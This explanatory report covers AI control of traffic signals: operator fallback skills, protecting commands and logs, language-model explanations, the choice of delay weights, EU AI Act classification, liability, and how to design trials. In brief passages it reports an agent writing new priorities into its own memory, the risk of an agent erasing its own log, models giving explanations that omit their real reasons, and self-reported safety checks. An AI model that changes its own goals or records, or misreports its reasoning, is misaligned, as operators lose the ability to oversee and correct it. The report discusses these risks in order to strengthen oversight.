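In June 2026 the county had another failure, with much milder effects. A break in a fibre-optic cable stopped staff from monitoring about 450 signals, but the signals kept running on schedule, a great improvement on the fallback in 2009. Because staff could not detect faults and thunderstorms were forecast, the county asked residents to report any dark signals to the police, according to MoCo Monitor's *Fiber Outage Blinds MCDOT to 450 Traffic Signals* (2026). It warned that the outage might last several days.

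### Keeping people who can do it by hand

Chaoyang's traffic police now spend less time changing the lights by hand, so they get less practice at it. Officers who stop doing this work will gradually forget which approach to hold back when a particular street fills up, and their successors may never learn it. AITPM similarly argues that agencies using SCATS need to record their history with the system and keep enough technical expertise to use it well.

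Rebuilding the skill takes weeks. A course that SCATS describes took more than nine months to develop. Twenty staff trained for four full days in each of three separate weeks, practised in a sandbox, a copy of the system that doesn't control real lights, and took a final assessment. Staff then retimed 38 signals for the closure of the Fremantle Traffic Bridge in Western Australia, gave traffic signal priority at 17 sites and put signals on a roundabout to meter its traffic. The course shows roughly how much teaching a team needs before it can take on a large disruption, but its effect on traffic is unknown because there is no comparison with untrained staff.

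Occasional practice on real streets would test more than a sandbox can. A city might have staff run a few junctions by hand for an hour each month, at a time when a mistake would do little harm. Drivers might wait slightly longer, but the city would learn whether its operators can still do the job and whether its stored plans and override equipment still work.

It would also need a written plan for running without its usual systems. Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, published a framework for this in *Transport Management Centre Responses to Intrusive System Change Outages* (2025). The framework includes tools for writing "degraded operations plans", which set out what a control room will keep doing when part of its technology is unavailable, and it treats training and testing as part of the preparation. For an AI controller, the plan would also need to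 cover the case in which the software is running but staff no longer trust it. This is harder to judge than a computer failure, and the plan should name the person who decides.

### Protecting commands and logs

People can take over from the system only if the signals respond to commands from authorised operators. An audit in New South Wales found that the protections on the state's traffic systems were only partly effective at detecting and preventing incidents, and that unauthorised access could have disrupted traffic (ITS International's *New South Wales traffic management systems vulnerable, audit finds*). An AI agent adds another account that can send commands, and an intruder who controlled that account could do anything the agent is permitted to do.

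Jan and colleagues' design includes several standard protections. Components must verify each other's identity before exchanging messages, each component's permissions depend on its role, and a gateway passes on only correctly formatted commands. A log records decisions, messages and control actions. The researchers tested traffic performance in a simulation but reported no test of these protections.

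Most of these safeguards also protect against unauthorised users rather than mistakes. If the agent sends a 5-second green instead of a 50-second one, the command still comes from an authorised account in the correct format. Catching the error requires a check on the green time, preferably in the roadside controller, which the agent can't reprogram. A limit on how many junctions can change at once would contain errors that look reasonable individually. For example, a plan to retime twenty junctions in one minute should probably need a person's approval.

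The log needs protection from the agent too. Software that can edit its own record could erase the evidence of a fault, even by accident, for example through a routine that deletes old files to save space. A separate computer should keep the log, and the agent should be able to add entries but not change them. The log should record what the sensors reported, which version of the software was running, what command the agent sent and what the lamps then showed. Without the last item, investigators wouldn't know whether a controller had rejected the command or applied it, say, 20 seconds late.

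### How much a written explanation is worth

A log of numbers is hard to read at rush hour, so several designs have a language model explain the system's choices in plain words. An operator who reads that the software lengthened the north–south green because a queue was growing knows which camera to check. Explanations could also speed up shift handovers or help new operators learn what a normal evening looks like.

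But an explanation can fit a decision without describing how the software made it. In the max-pressure example, 12 cars were waiting north–south and 9 east–west, and east–west got the green because the street ahead was empty. A language model given only the two queue lengths and the result might write that the east–west drivers had been waiting longer, which is plausible but wrong. An operator who believed it might spend ten minutes looking at the waiting-time settings, which the controller doesn't use.

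Operators don't need to take the risk with max-pressure, because the screen can show the pressures themselves, such as "east–west 9, north–south 8", and a language model can explain them to someone new to the job. Operators of a trained neural network most need an explanation but are least able to check it, because the network has no such simple numbers to show.

An explanation may be unreliable even if the model that wrote it also made the decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A), even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. The experiment used early models and questions unrelated to traffic, but it shows that a fluent explanation of a decision can leave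 out what drove it.

Shi proposes scoring explanations by how often they are consistent with the traffic and the final action. The published scores are placeholders. Even with real data, the measure would miss this problem, because the false explanation about waiting times could pass if those drivers happened to have waited longer. Shi's output format also includes a field where the language model reports its own safety check, with text such as "No constraint violation detected". Ordinary code does the actual safety check, and an operator's screen should show that result instead.

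In a more demanding test, engineers change the stated reason and check whether the decision changes. If the explanation for extending a green is that 16 cars were queuing to the north, they can rerun the controller on the same data with 8. If it still extends the green, the queue probably didn't cause the decision, or at least not by itself. Engineers need a copy of the controller and a complete record of its inputs for this, but they can then run hundreds of tests overnight without touching a real signal. Until an explanation system has passed such tests, operators are better off treating its explanations as suggestions about where to look.

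## Who sets its goals, and who answers for what it does?

The software can have the wrong goal even when we can fully explain why it turned a light green. Suppose a bus carrying 40 people reaches a junction at the same moment as 20 cars carrying 26 people in total on the cross street, and whichever side goes second loses ten seconds. A program that minimizes total vehicle delay lets the cars go first, because holding them would add 200 vehicle-seconds of delay and holding the bus would add 10. If it minimizes delay to people instead, the bus goes first, because holding it would add 400 person-seconds, compared with 260 for the cars.

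Now add 15 pedestrians who can cross only while the cars have green, and whom the program detects as a single button press.

| What the program counts | Bus side | Car side | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1 | 20 | Cars |
| People in vehicles | 40 | 26 | Bus |
| People in vehicles, plus one button press | 40 | 27 | Bus |
| Everyone | 40 | 41 | Cars and pedestrians |

A designer can also give each group a weight. If a pedestrian counts w times as much as a bus passenger, the car side scores 26 + 15w and outscores the bus only if w is above 0.93. A city that has never discussed pedestrians has still implicitly chosen a value for w, probably close to zero.

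To count people, the program also needs to know how many each vehicle carries. In the second row, the bus goes first only if it carries more than 26 people. A program that assumes 15 people on every bus will hold back a full bus at rush hour, and one that assumes 40 will stop the cars for an empty bus at night. A bus running ahead of schedule may gain nothing from a green light, because it will have to wait at a later stop anyway.

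Side streets lose out for a different reason. Suppose letting one driver out delays 30 people on the main road by 15 seconds each, or 450 person-seconds. A program that minimises total delay would let the driver out only if that saved them more than seven and a half minutes. Most people would find such a wait absurd, so someone has to set a maximum, perhaps two minutes.

### Who approves the weights?

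Traffic engineers made these choices long before AI. SCOOT's usual measure of success, queues and stops, already left out people waiting to cross. Now more of the choices are built into a supplier's reward function or default settings, where the city's own engineers may never see them. In TrafficClaw, the agent wrote new priorities into its own memory.

An elected council is the obvious body to decide whose time matters most, but few councillors could say whether a weight should be 0.2 or 0.4. They could, however, choose between results. Suppose a simulation of one district with 3,000 drivers and 800 pedestrians an hour produces two options:

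| Setting | Average driver's wait | Average pedestrian's wait | Total for everyone, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 s | 70 s | 48.9 hours |
| B | 44 s | 45 s | 46.7 hours |

A program that counts only vehicles would choose A, while one that counts people equally would choose B, which delays each driver by four seconds but saves each pedestrian 25. A councillor can vote on this choice without knowing what a reward function is. Engineers would then find weights that produce the chosen result, and a named official would approve them.

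Drivers can already press for more green time by phoning the traffic department, and nobody else hears about it. A council vote on the system's goals would at least leave a record, though it might also politicise signal timing and favour drivers who complain loudly. Voting on every junction would be impractical, so a council might set a few rules for the whole city, such as counting people instead of vehicles and letting no pedestrian wait more than 90 seconds, and leave the rest to its engineers.

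### One bad decision and five organisations

Suppose that at 8:10 one morning the software gives 15 extra seconds of green to a road that leads into a street blocked by roadworks. Cars fill the junction and delay an ambulance on the cross street by six minutes. Investigators find that five organisations or people contributed to the delay.

| Who | What went wrong | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
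| City | Set no limit on sending cars into a full street | The approved goals and limits, with dates and signatures |
| Supplier | Wrote software that accepted old data without a warning | Software version, test results, list of known weaknesses |
| Integrator, the firm that connected the software to the street equipment | Assigned a camera to the wrong approach | Configuration file and the results of the installation test |
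| Data provider | Sent road speeds that were ten minutes old | Each message, with the time of measurement and the time of arrival |
| Operator | Cleared a warning at 8:12 without acting | Log of alarms, screens and actions |

Each party can blame another. The data provider can argue that the software should have rejected outdated speed data, and the software supplier can say that the camera would have shown the queue if the integrator had connected it properly. The operator may have had 60 other warnings that hour, in which case the city's staffing is part of the cause.

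With complete records, engineers can rerun the decision and correct one fault at a time. If correcting either the old speed data or the wrongly assigned camera would have prevented the extra green, the decision needed both faults. Engineers can't tell from the rerun who should pay, because that depends on who had agreed to check what. If the contract requires the supplier to reject any reading more than two minutes old, the supplier has a weak defence. Without such a rule, the lawyers will argue about what a careful supplier would have done.

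A missing record can make the wrong party look responsible. If the log records when speed data arrived but not when they were measured, old data look current, and the blame shifts from the data provider to the software.

### When the city becomes the provider

Under the EU AI Act, a city that buys a finished signal controller is normally its deployer, and the supplier is its provider. But under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A city could become the provider of a signal controller by accident if its engineers bought software that only forecasts congestion and used the forecasts to control the lights.

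Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the original supplier must then give the new provider technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system. A licence containing that term could therefore leave a city with all the new provider's duties but little of this information.

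A company that supplies a model, tool or service for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider what information and technical access it will give. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. In theory, the requirement covers an agent built on a downloadable language model, but it is hard to see how an integrator would get a written agreement from a company whose model it downloaded for free.

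It is still unclear when a deployer takes on a provider's responsibilities. CDT Europe, a digital rights group, has asked the European Commission to specify this, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*.

### Which traffic systems are high-risk in the EU?

Annex III of the AI Act includes AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic in its list of high-risk uses. High-risk systems are legal, but they must meet requirements including those on risk management, data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight.

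The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how the Commission interprets that phrase and give the examples below. The condition in the right-hand column is that a member state has designated the road authority or operator as a critical entity, meaning an organisation whose services society depends on.

| What the AI system does | High-risk? | Only if the user is a critical entity? |
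|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | Yes |
| Exchanges data with road users, gives some of them priority and tells them how long a light will stay red | Yes | Yes |
| Translates in real time between a control centre and drivers | Yes | Yes |
| Analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes | No | – |
| Predicts when road infrastructure will need maintenance | No | – |
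| Ranks emergency calls or dispatches ambulances | Yes | No |

Of the systems described earlier, Alexandria's counting software would fall outside the high-risk class, but software like Chaoyang's would be in it if a designated authority in Europe used it.

Google's Green Light is harder to classify. It resembles the analytics example because engineers decide whether to use its recommendations. However, the European Commission also writes that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose falls within Annex III, so a provider can't take a signal controller out of the high-risk class by adding an approval step. A person's role matters only as evidence that the software does a narrow or preparatory task. A tool that lists badly timed junctions for an engineer to study probably meets that description, but one that writes a complete plan and applies it to the signals after a single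 click seems much more like a controller.

Under the draft, a supplier also can't avoid high-risk status by dividing the work among several agents. If one agent diagnoses congestion, another writes a plan and a third sends it to the lights, they count as a single system when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The draft mentions agentic systems by name on this point.

Under the condition about critical entities, two neighbouring cities could run identical software on similar streets, yet only the one with a designated road authority would have to follow the high-risk rules. The list of essential services also leaves out traffic management where it isn't an essential part of a public body's general activity, which may exclude some small towns. An authority doesn't have to tell its supplier that it has been designated. It can instead require compliance in the contract, as the draft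 suggests, but residents may have no way to find out whether the rules protect them.

This condition is also an interpretation. The Act refers to the definition of critical infrastructure in the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive, and the Commission infers from this that the user must be a designated entity. A court might disagree. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national regulators are likely to follow the Commission, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

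Whether the Act applies depends first on whether the software is an AI system. In separate guidelines from February 2025, the Commission excluded some simple rule-based programs and long-established optimisation methods. A supplier might argue on this basis that a SCOOT-style controller falls outside the Act, even if it can cause the same congestion as a trained neural network.

### Optimising traffic or protecting people?

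The draft excludes systems that are merely "optimisation-oriented" but includes software that adjusts traffic lights, even though most such software exists to optimise traffic by reducing delay. The European Commission's reason for including it is that it limits physical harm by directly protecting the physical integrity of the traffic management system. This describes a signal-timing program poorly, because at most junctions the part that protects people from conflicting green lights is the conflict monitor, which has no AI in it.

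But the draft also says that deciding whether something is a safety component should take into account whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A supplier could argue that its software isn't a safety component because the conflict monitor and minimum green times in the roadside cabinet prevent it from causing a collision, whatever it does.

The example of software that exchanges data with road users has a better justification, which lists collisions, gridlock and blocked ambulances as dangers of a malfunction. A conflict monitor can't prevent gridlock or blocked ambulances, because legal green signals can cause both.

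The July amendment changed the legal text after the Commission had published its draft. In four steps, the law now works like this:

1. A component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them.
2. The provider determines the intended purpose. The Act's definition of that term includes what the provider writes in its sales material, so a brochure that promises fewer crashes could count against a supplier.
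3. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation is not a safety component.
4. Despite step 3, AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety is one.

A timing program whose only stated aim is to cut delay would leave the high-risk class at step 3 but could return at step 4. Whether it returns depends on what counts as a failure that endangers people. If only conflicting greens count, the cabinet's protections keep most signal software out of the class. If a blocked ambulance also counts, the class includes almost any program that controls a whole district. The broader reading seems more convincing, because the Commission treats obstructed emergency services as a direct risk in its example, and because a district-wide error can delay several ambulances at once.

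Even on that reading, the word "malfunction" may not cover a controller that works as its designers intended but keeps a side street on red for ten minutes because its objective ignores side streets. London's dispatch system in 1992 also worked as intended on the days when it left callers waiting.

ERTICO is a European partnership of companies and public bodies working on transport technology. Its article *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026) tells the industry that systems used solely for performance optimisation are now explicitly excluded, but doesn't mention the exception in step 4. It also gives traffic management infrastructure as an example of what the high-risk rules will cover from December 2027, so even ERTICO doesn't appear to think the exclusion exempts the whole sector.

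### TM2.0's case for a narrower rule

TM2.0, an ERTICO platform with 42 public and private members, wants the law to assess software by what it can do to the street. Its 2023 position paper, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, calls the set of actions that a system can trigger its "functional space". A speed-limit program that can display only 20 to 50 km/h can never advise 130, however badly its AI performs. People define and check that range in advance, so nobody needs to understand the model.

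TM2.0 applies this idea to eight uses of AI. It rates signals that adapt to traffic as low in safety criticality if they can show only non-conflicting greens. The rating would be high only if no built-in safety mechanism stopped the software from turning every light green at once.

Limits outside the software are more dependable than promises about the software, and TM2.0's idea gives suppliers a reason to build them. But in countries where every cabinet has a conflict monitor, its high-risk category would be almost empty. Chaoyang's platform, which can gridlock a district, would get the same rating as a single actuated signal, which can only delay traffic on one street.

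The paper rates adaptive speed limits as medium in criticality because a sequence of signs reading 110, 30, 110 and 30 would make drivers brake and accelerate dangerously, even though each limit is permissible on its own. Signals can fail in the same way, through a series of greens that are each harmless. TM2.0 also recommends considering how many people an incident affects, for how long and over how wide an area. By those criteria, a district-wide signal controller would be considerably more critical than the paper's table indicates.

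ERTICO reports that TM2.0, in a later open letter, asked the EU's AI Office to hold a dedicated consultation with the sector and to interpret risk proportionately, distinguishing advisory tools from autonomous systems. TM2.0's members include ministries and cities as well as suppliers, so its view isn't only commercial, but many members would bear the cost of compliance.

### When do the rules apply?

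The high-risk rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late. A system already in use on that date normally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that switches on a new controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the requirements apply.

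The guidelines are not yet final. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and has said it will adopt a final version by the end of the year. It appears not to have published one by early December, and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a help page with the same traffic-light examples, still refers to the draft. The final version will have to take account of the July amendment, so the examples may change.

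### Emergency calls and dispatch

Annex III covers emergency services separately. AI is high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate or classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical help, or to set priorities for dispatching them. This classification doesn't depend on whether the system is a "safety component" or whether the service is a critical entity.

Tools that only assist a person usually count as high-risk too. The European Commission gives the example of software that listens to a call and alerts the call taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency. This software is high-risk because it helps to classify the call, even though the call taker decides. Software that transcribes a poor-quality call and picks out keywords is not high-risk, because it doesn't evaluate anything. The difference is small in practice, since software that prints "not breathing" in red in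 a transcript is arguably already helping to classify the call.

The rule does not cover forecasts unless their purpose is to decide when or where to send crews. A program that models how a wildfire may spread is exempt, but one that also recommends where to send firefighters is high-risk. Preparatory work is also exempt, such as analysing flood risk in advance so that a commander can decide where to place equipment.

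None of the draft's examples covers software that both chooses an ambulance and changes the traffic lights to clear its route. Since the draft assesses linked components together, such software would probably be high-risk because of its dispatch component, even in a city whose road authority is not a critical entity. A separate signal-preemption program that responds to requests from dispatch would be classified under the road-traffic rule.

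### Who pays when something goes wrong?

The AI Act regulates products and their use but doesn't provide compensation for injured people. For that, Europeans will rely mainly on national law and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without the victim having to prove carelessness, and it treats software as a product. It can also cover a digital service that a product needs to function. Its example is a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system, so the data provider in the 8:10 incident might be liable too.

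A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This would help the ambulance patient, who has no other way to examine the software. The patient would still have to prove that the six-minute delay made the injury worse, although the directive lets courts ease that burden when a case is exceptionally complex.

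The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not wasted time. If 5,000 people each lose six minutes, they lose 500 hours in total but have no claim under the directive. Most of the harm from badly timed signals is wasted time, so the people who choose the timings will rarely be held to account through compensation law.

In the United States, liability depends on the state, and cities often have some immunity for planning decisions. In *Weiss v. Fote* (1960), people injured in a crash in Buffalo argued that a traffic signal left too short an interval between one street's green and the other's. New York's highest court held that a jury could not second-guess the timing, because the city's safety board had approved it after a study. A city loses this protection if its study was plainly inadequate or the plan had no reasonable basis, and it must keep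 reviewing the plan once it is in use. In *Turturro v. City of New York* (2016), the same court upheld a verdict against the city, which had received complaints about speeding on a road but had not adequately studied how to slow the traffic.

It is unclear how this immunity applies when software picks a new timing every cycle, because it protects decisions that officials have considered. If a city studied the objective and limits and formally approved them, it could argue that each timing follows from that decision. If it accepted the supplier's default weights without looking at them, there may be no considered decision to protect. A city therefore benefits from recording who approved the weights and on what evidence.

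In Texas, by contrast, the Tort Claims Act generally protects a city from claims over a malfunctioning signal unless the city fails to fix it within a reasonable time after receiving notice. With AI control, someone would have to decide whether an automatic alarm counts as notice if no human read it. American courts also disagree about when software is a product, which makes claims against the supplier less predictable than under the new European rule.

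China's Civil Code makes producers liable for harm from defective products. A Supreme People's Court interpretation also makes road managers liable for accidents caused by defects in a road's management or maintenance, unless they can prove they met the applicable laws and standards. This puts more of the burden of proof on the authority than New York's rule does. But the interpretation was written with physical defects and missing warnings in mind, and it less clearly covers a badly chosen green time. Also, the traffic police usually run the signals, and they are often not the road's manager.

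### What contracts and registers can add

A city can obtain through its contract much of what the law doesn't guarantee. For a signal system, the most useful terms would give it:

- a copy of every log in a format it can read without the supplier's software
- the right to see and change the objective weights
- notice of each software update, and the right to refuse it or go back
- a list of the conditions in which the controller performs badly
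- the data and settings it needs to change supplier

Cities buying AI systems can use published model terms. San José, California, founded the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that publishes a template agreement for AI vendors and a fact sheet for them to fill in. An EU-supported group has published model clauses for public buyers, with a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk. A small town would probably find it easier to insist on standard terms than to negotiate its own.

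Payment terms can undermine the approved goals. For example, a supplier that earns a bonus if average car delay falls by 10% has a reason to take green time from pedestrians, whose waits don't affect the bonus, whatever weights the council voted for. The city should pay for the same mix of results it asked the software to pursue, or pay a flat fee.

Public registers let residents see which algorithms a city uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched theirs in 2020, and San José publishes one with descriptions of the AI systems it has reviewed. Residents would learn very little about a traffic controller from a general description such as "uses AI to improve traffic flow". A useful entry would state what the system may change and at which junctions, whether it counts people or vehicles, the longest wait it allows, who approved those choices and when they last changed.

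China also has an algorithm register, but it wouldn't normally apply to signal controllers, because they don't recommend content. Since 2022, internet services whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details with the national internet regulator. The public's information about Chaoyang and Haidian comes from newspaper reports, which don't give the weights.

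### Gaps in the law, the records and the enforcement

Some problems need new rules rather than better paperwork. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effects that many kinds of high-risk system will have on people's fundamental rights, but it exempts critical infrastructure, including road traffic. Article 86 gives people affected by certain AI decisions a right to an explanation, with the same exemption. A city can therefore comply with the Act without ever examining whether its signals make people wait longer in one neighbourhood than in another. Whether national equality law fills this gap will vary by country.

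In other cases the law would work, but the evidence may be deleted before anyone sues. The Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, while an injured person has three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive. A patient who sues after a year may find that the city legally deleted the relevant log six months earlier. The city could prevent this by keeping logs for three years, or by saving them automatically after every crash and delayed ambulance. Public information is also limited, because Article 49 requires critical-infrastructure systems to be registered nationally instead of in the EU's public database.

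Enforcement also has problems. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. But by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). They had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Until the other standards appear, a supplier and a regulator may disagree about what adequate accuracy or oversight means for a traffic controller. The Act also lets each member state decide how far its regulators can fine public authorities. If a country rules out such fines, a city that ran a controller without oversight would pay nothing, even though the supplier could face a large fine for documenting it badly.

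## What would a sound evaluation need to show?

Before a trial starts, a city should write down which results would make it reject the system. Otherwise the supplier can present almost any outcome as a success. If drivers save no time, for example, it can point to fewer stops or steadier journey times instead.

An evaluation has six claims to test. The limits in this table are illustrative, and each city would have to choose its own.

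| Claim | Measure | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| It beats a well-tuned conventional controller | Average delay per person, including people still waiting to enter the area | The trial can't distinguish the saving from zero |
| It doesn't raise crash risk | Serious near misses per 1,000 road users, by type; crashes over several years | The trial can't rule out a 10% rise in any serious type of near miss |
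| It doesn't shift delay onto pedestrians or other districts | Average and longest waits at crossings; delay on roads just outside the area | Pedestrians wait over 5 seconds longer on average, anyone waits over 90 seconds, or delay outside the area rises by over 2% |
| It serves emergency vehicles | Travel time on urgent calls, especially the slowest tenth | The slowest tenth of trips take over 30 seconds longer |
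| It degrades safely | Signal timings after a sensor, link or program fails | Any junction holds one phase beyond its maximum green, or takes more than two cycles to reach its stored plan |
| Staff can override it | Time from an operator's command to the change on the street | The command has no effect at some junction, or takes over two minutes |

The crash limit requires evidence that the system is safe. Suppose near misses between cars and pedestrians rise by 8% during a trial, with a margin of error of 18 percentage points. A report could truthfully say that the trial found no statistically significant increase, but the true rise could be as high as 26%. Under the limit in the table, the system fails until a longer trial narrows that range.

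A sound evaluation also needs a well-tuned baseline. FHWA's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies*, the US highway agency's 2013 advice on testing such systems, says that some evaluators deliberately make the "before" case as poor as possible. It suggests trying cheap fixes first, such as repairing broken detectors, synchronising clocks and updating the green-time splits. FHWA's *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (2021) reports that a study of a ten-junction road in Las Vegas found no significant improvement from the adaptive system SCATS over optimised plans for different times of day.

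Evaluators also have to decide where a journey begins. FHWA's guidance has test drivers start upstream of the queue at the first signal, so that the measured journey time includes any delay there.

### Tests that leave the street alone

The cheapest test is to replay months of recorded detector counts through the software and check what it would have done. This can reveal that it crashes on a missing reading, requests a forbidden phase or makes strange choices on the day of a football match. A replay can't measure delay, because the recorded traffic responded to the old signals. If the new software would have switched the green to the side road at 8:05, the recording still shows main-road cars leaving when they would have faced a red, and from then on the recorded queues differ from those the software would have produced.

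In a simulator, traffic responds to the new software, and engineers can test several controllers on the same morning's traffic. They should use the city's own street network. *LightSim* (2026) tested five controllers on networks from six cities and found that the rankings differed widely, with an average correlation of 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere and 0 no relationship. Max-pressure came first in four of the six cities, but a green-wave controller did best in Shanghai.

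The evaluation should also introduce deliberate errors into the simulation. Al Rafi and colleagues' benchmark is a good template, though a city would need to add pedestrians and test more of the problems in combination. A controller that fails when the errors are mild isn't ready for a street, but passing shows only that it can cope with the problems the testers thought of.

The supplier shouldn't see all the scenarios in advance. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, found that many benchmarks for language-model agents hold back too few test cases, or none, so developers can, even unintentionally, build agents that take shortcuts. The same could happen with a signal controller if its developers tuned it on the ten incidents in the city's test.

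Next, engineers can connect the software to a real signal controller in a laboratory while a simulator supplies the traffic. The University of Minnesota's *Smoother traffic flow through better signal timing* describes such a test of max-pressure control. The researchers modelled a real four-way junction in Hennepin County, and the software sent its timings to the type of controller the county uses. The software worked with that controller, according to Minnesota Transportation Research's *Refining Max Pressure Traffic Signal Control to Improve Traffic Flow* (2025). The researchers left its safety and operation on real roads to a later field test.

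A laboratory is also the best place to test failures. In its guidance, FHWA calls it "absolutely essential" to find out what happens when a component goes offline, and warns that some adaptive systems can get stuck in one phase for long periods. Testers can unplug a detector, cut the link or stop the program halfway through a change of plan, then time how long the controller takes to reach its stored timings. These tests can show that the equipment works together and fails safely, but they provide little evidence about delay because the traffic is simulated.

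### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system runs on live data and a computer records its decisions, but the old controller keeps running the lights. Engineers learn how often data arrive late, how many alarms staff would get and how many of the software's plans would break a limit. They can also review a sample of the decisions where the two controllers disagree. If software at 62 junctions makes 22,320 decisions an hour and disagrees with the old controller on 2% of them, engineers have about 450 cases an hour to choose from.

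Shadow mode has the same weakness as a replay, because the traffic is responding to the old controller. Engineers can partly solve this by having the software forecast the queues that will follow from the old controller's timings, then comparing each forecast with the real queue a few minutes later. If the forecasts are poor for the old controller's timings, they are unlikely to be better for the software's own. Good forecasts still don't show that the software's choices would reduce delay.

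### Switching back and forth

A switchback trial can measure a new controller's effect on real traffic. The same streets switch between the new controller and the old one, with the controller for each period chosen at random. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) defines the basic version, in which experimenters randomly pick a fixed number of periods for the new treatment and every unit in the trial switches at the same time.

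Traffic engineers have recommended something similar for years. The trade magazine Roads & Bridges argued for randomised on and off days over a reasonably long period instead of short before-and-after studies. FHWA's guidance proposes on/off testing as best practice wherever possible, but acknowledges that turning a system off meets political resistance, because people tend to think the city is making traffic worse on purpose.

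Each period should probably last a whole day. In an earlier example, a queue of 70 extra cars took 35 minutes to clear. If the controllers swapped every hour, the new one could spend more than half its hour clearing the old one's queue, and that delay would count against the new one. Statisticians call this carry-over. Switching at 3 a.m., when the streets are almost empty, avoids most of it.

A trial with longer periods has fewer of them, a disadvantage that *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) points out for trials on computer networks. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) works out how to space the random switches when an effect lasts for a known number of periods. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024), whose main example is ride-hailing, uses earlier experiments to choose a schedule. A city could likewise use its first month of switching to learn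 how long the effects of a change last.

All the junctions in a district need to switch controllers together. If only alternate junctions ran the new software, they could push queues onto their neighbours and make the old controller's results look worse. Queues can also spill over at the edge of the district. On a computer network, experimenters can choose links whose traffic doesn't interact with the rest, but few city districts are that isolated, so evaluators should also measure delay on the surrounding roads.

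### How many days does a trial need?

The number of days depends on how much delay varies from day to day and how small an improvement the city wants to detect. Suppose average daily delay varies by 12% (one standard deviation) and the city wants to detect a 5% cut. For each controller, the trial needs about

2 × 7.84 × (12 / 5)² = 90 days.

The 2 is there because both averages are uncertain. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real 5% cut. The trial needs 180 days in total for the two controllers, or 36 weeks if it uses only weekdays. Detecting a 2.5% cut would take four times as long.

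The formula assumes that days are independent, but they often aren't, because a school holiday or a spell of rain affects several days in a row. If one controller runs on most of the holiday, the comparison is unfair. Evaluators can reduce this problem by pairing each day with the same weekday a week later and tossing a coin to decide which of the two gets the new controller. If delays on paired days have a correlation of 0.5, the trial needs only about 45 days for each controller.

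Published field tests are often much shorter. *Coping with Large Traffic Volumes in Schedule-Driven Traffic Signal Control* (2019) describes one from July 2016. The existing version of Pittsburgh's adaptive system ran at 23 junctions for three weekday rush hours, and a new version ran for three more the following week. Average queues were 15% shorter with the new version. If daily variation was 12%, a trial with three days for each version could reliably detect only a difference of about 27% or more. The improvement may be real, but six days are too few to distinguish it from normal variation in traffic.

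FHWA ran a longer on/off test in Mesa, Arizona, where an adaptive system had been in use for over a year. The city went back to ordinary coordinated plans for about 30 days. Drivers made 17 to 30 test runs on each of eight routes under each kind of control. FHWA judged average travel times equal on five routes, slightly shorter with the ordinary plans on two, and shorter with adaptive control on one. Readings from thousands of Bluetooth devices also showed negligible differences on average.

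The averages hid the fact that the adaptive system favoured one direction on Power Road at the other's expense, although the city wanted smooth traffic in both. FHWA's analysis is inconsistent about which direction the system favoured because different measures gave different answers, which is a good reason to choose the main measure in advance. The test also ran each system in blocks of days instead of on randomly chosen days. One comparison set adaptive control on 4–15 November against the ordinary plans on 16–21 November, so a change in traffic between the two periods could have affected the result.

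### Traffic that faster roads attract

A switchback trial can't show how drivers respond to a permanent improvement. Some drivers will change their route or time of travel after a permanent launch, but few will do so during the trial, because the controller changes at random from day to day and they can't plan around it.

Suppose 1,000 drivers an hour each lose 100 seconds at a group of signals, and the new controller cuts that to 95. If the faster road attracts another 60 drivers and the delay stays at 95 seconds each, the total rises from 100,000 to 100,700 seconds an hour, so the city would be wrong to report a 5% fall in total delay. The controller may still be a success, because some of the 60 may have left streets that are now quieter, and others may be making a worthwhile trip that they used to avoid.

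To measure this effect, a city could launch the system in several districts a few months apart, in random order, and compare traffic counts with those in districts still waiting. Simulation can help with planning. *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (2026) simulated 60 days in downtown Denver, with demand changing daily in response to signal timings. The city would still need street data to measure how quickly real drivers adapt.

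### Why six months without a crash proves little

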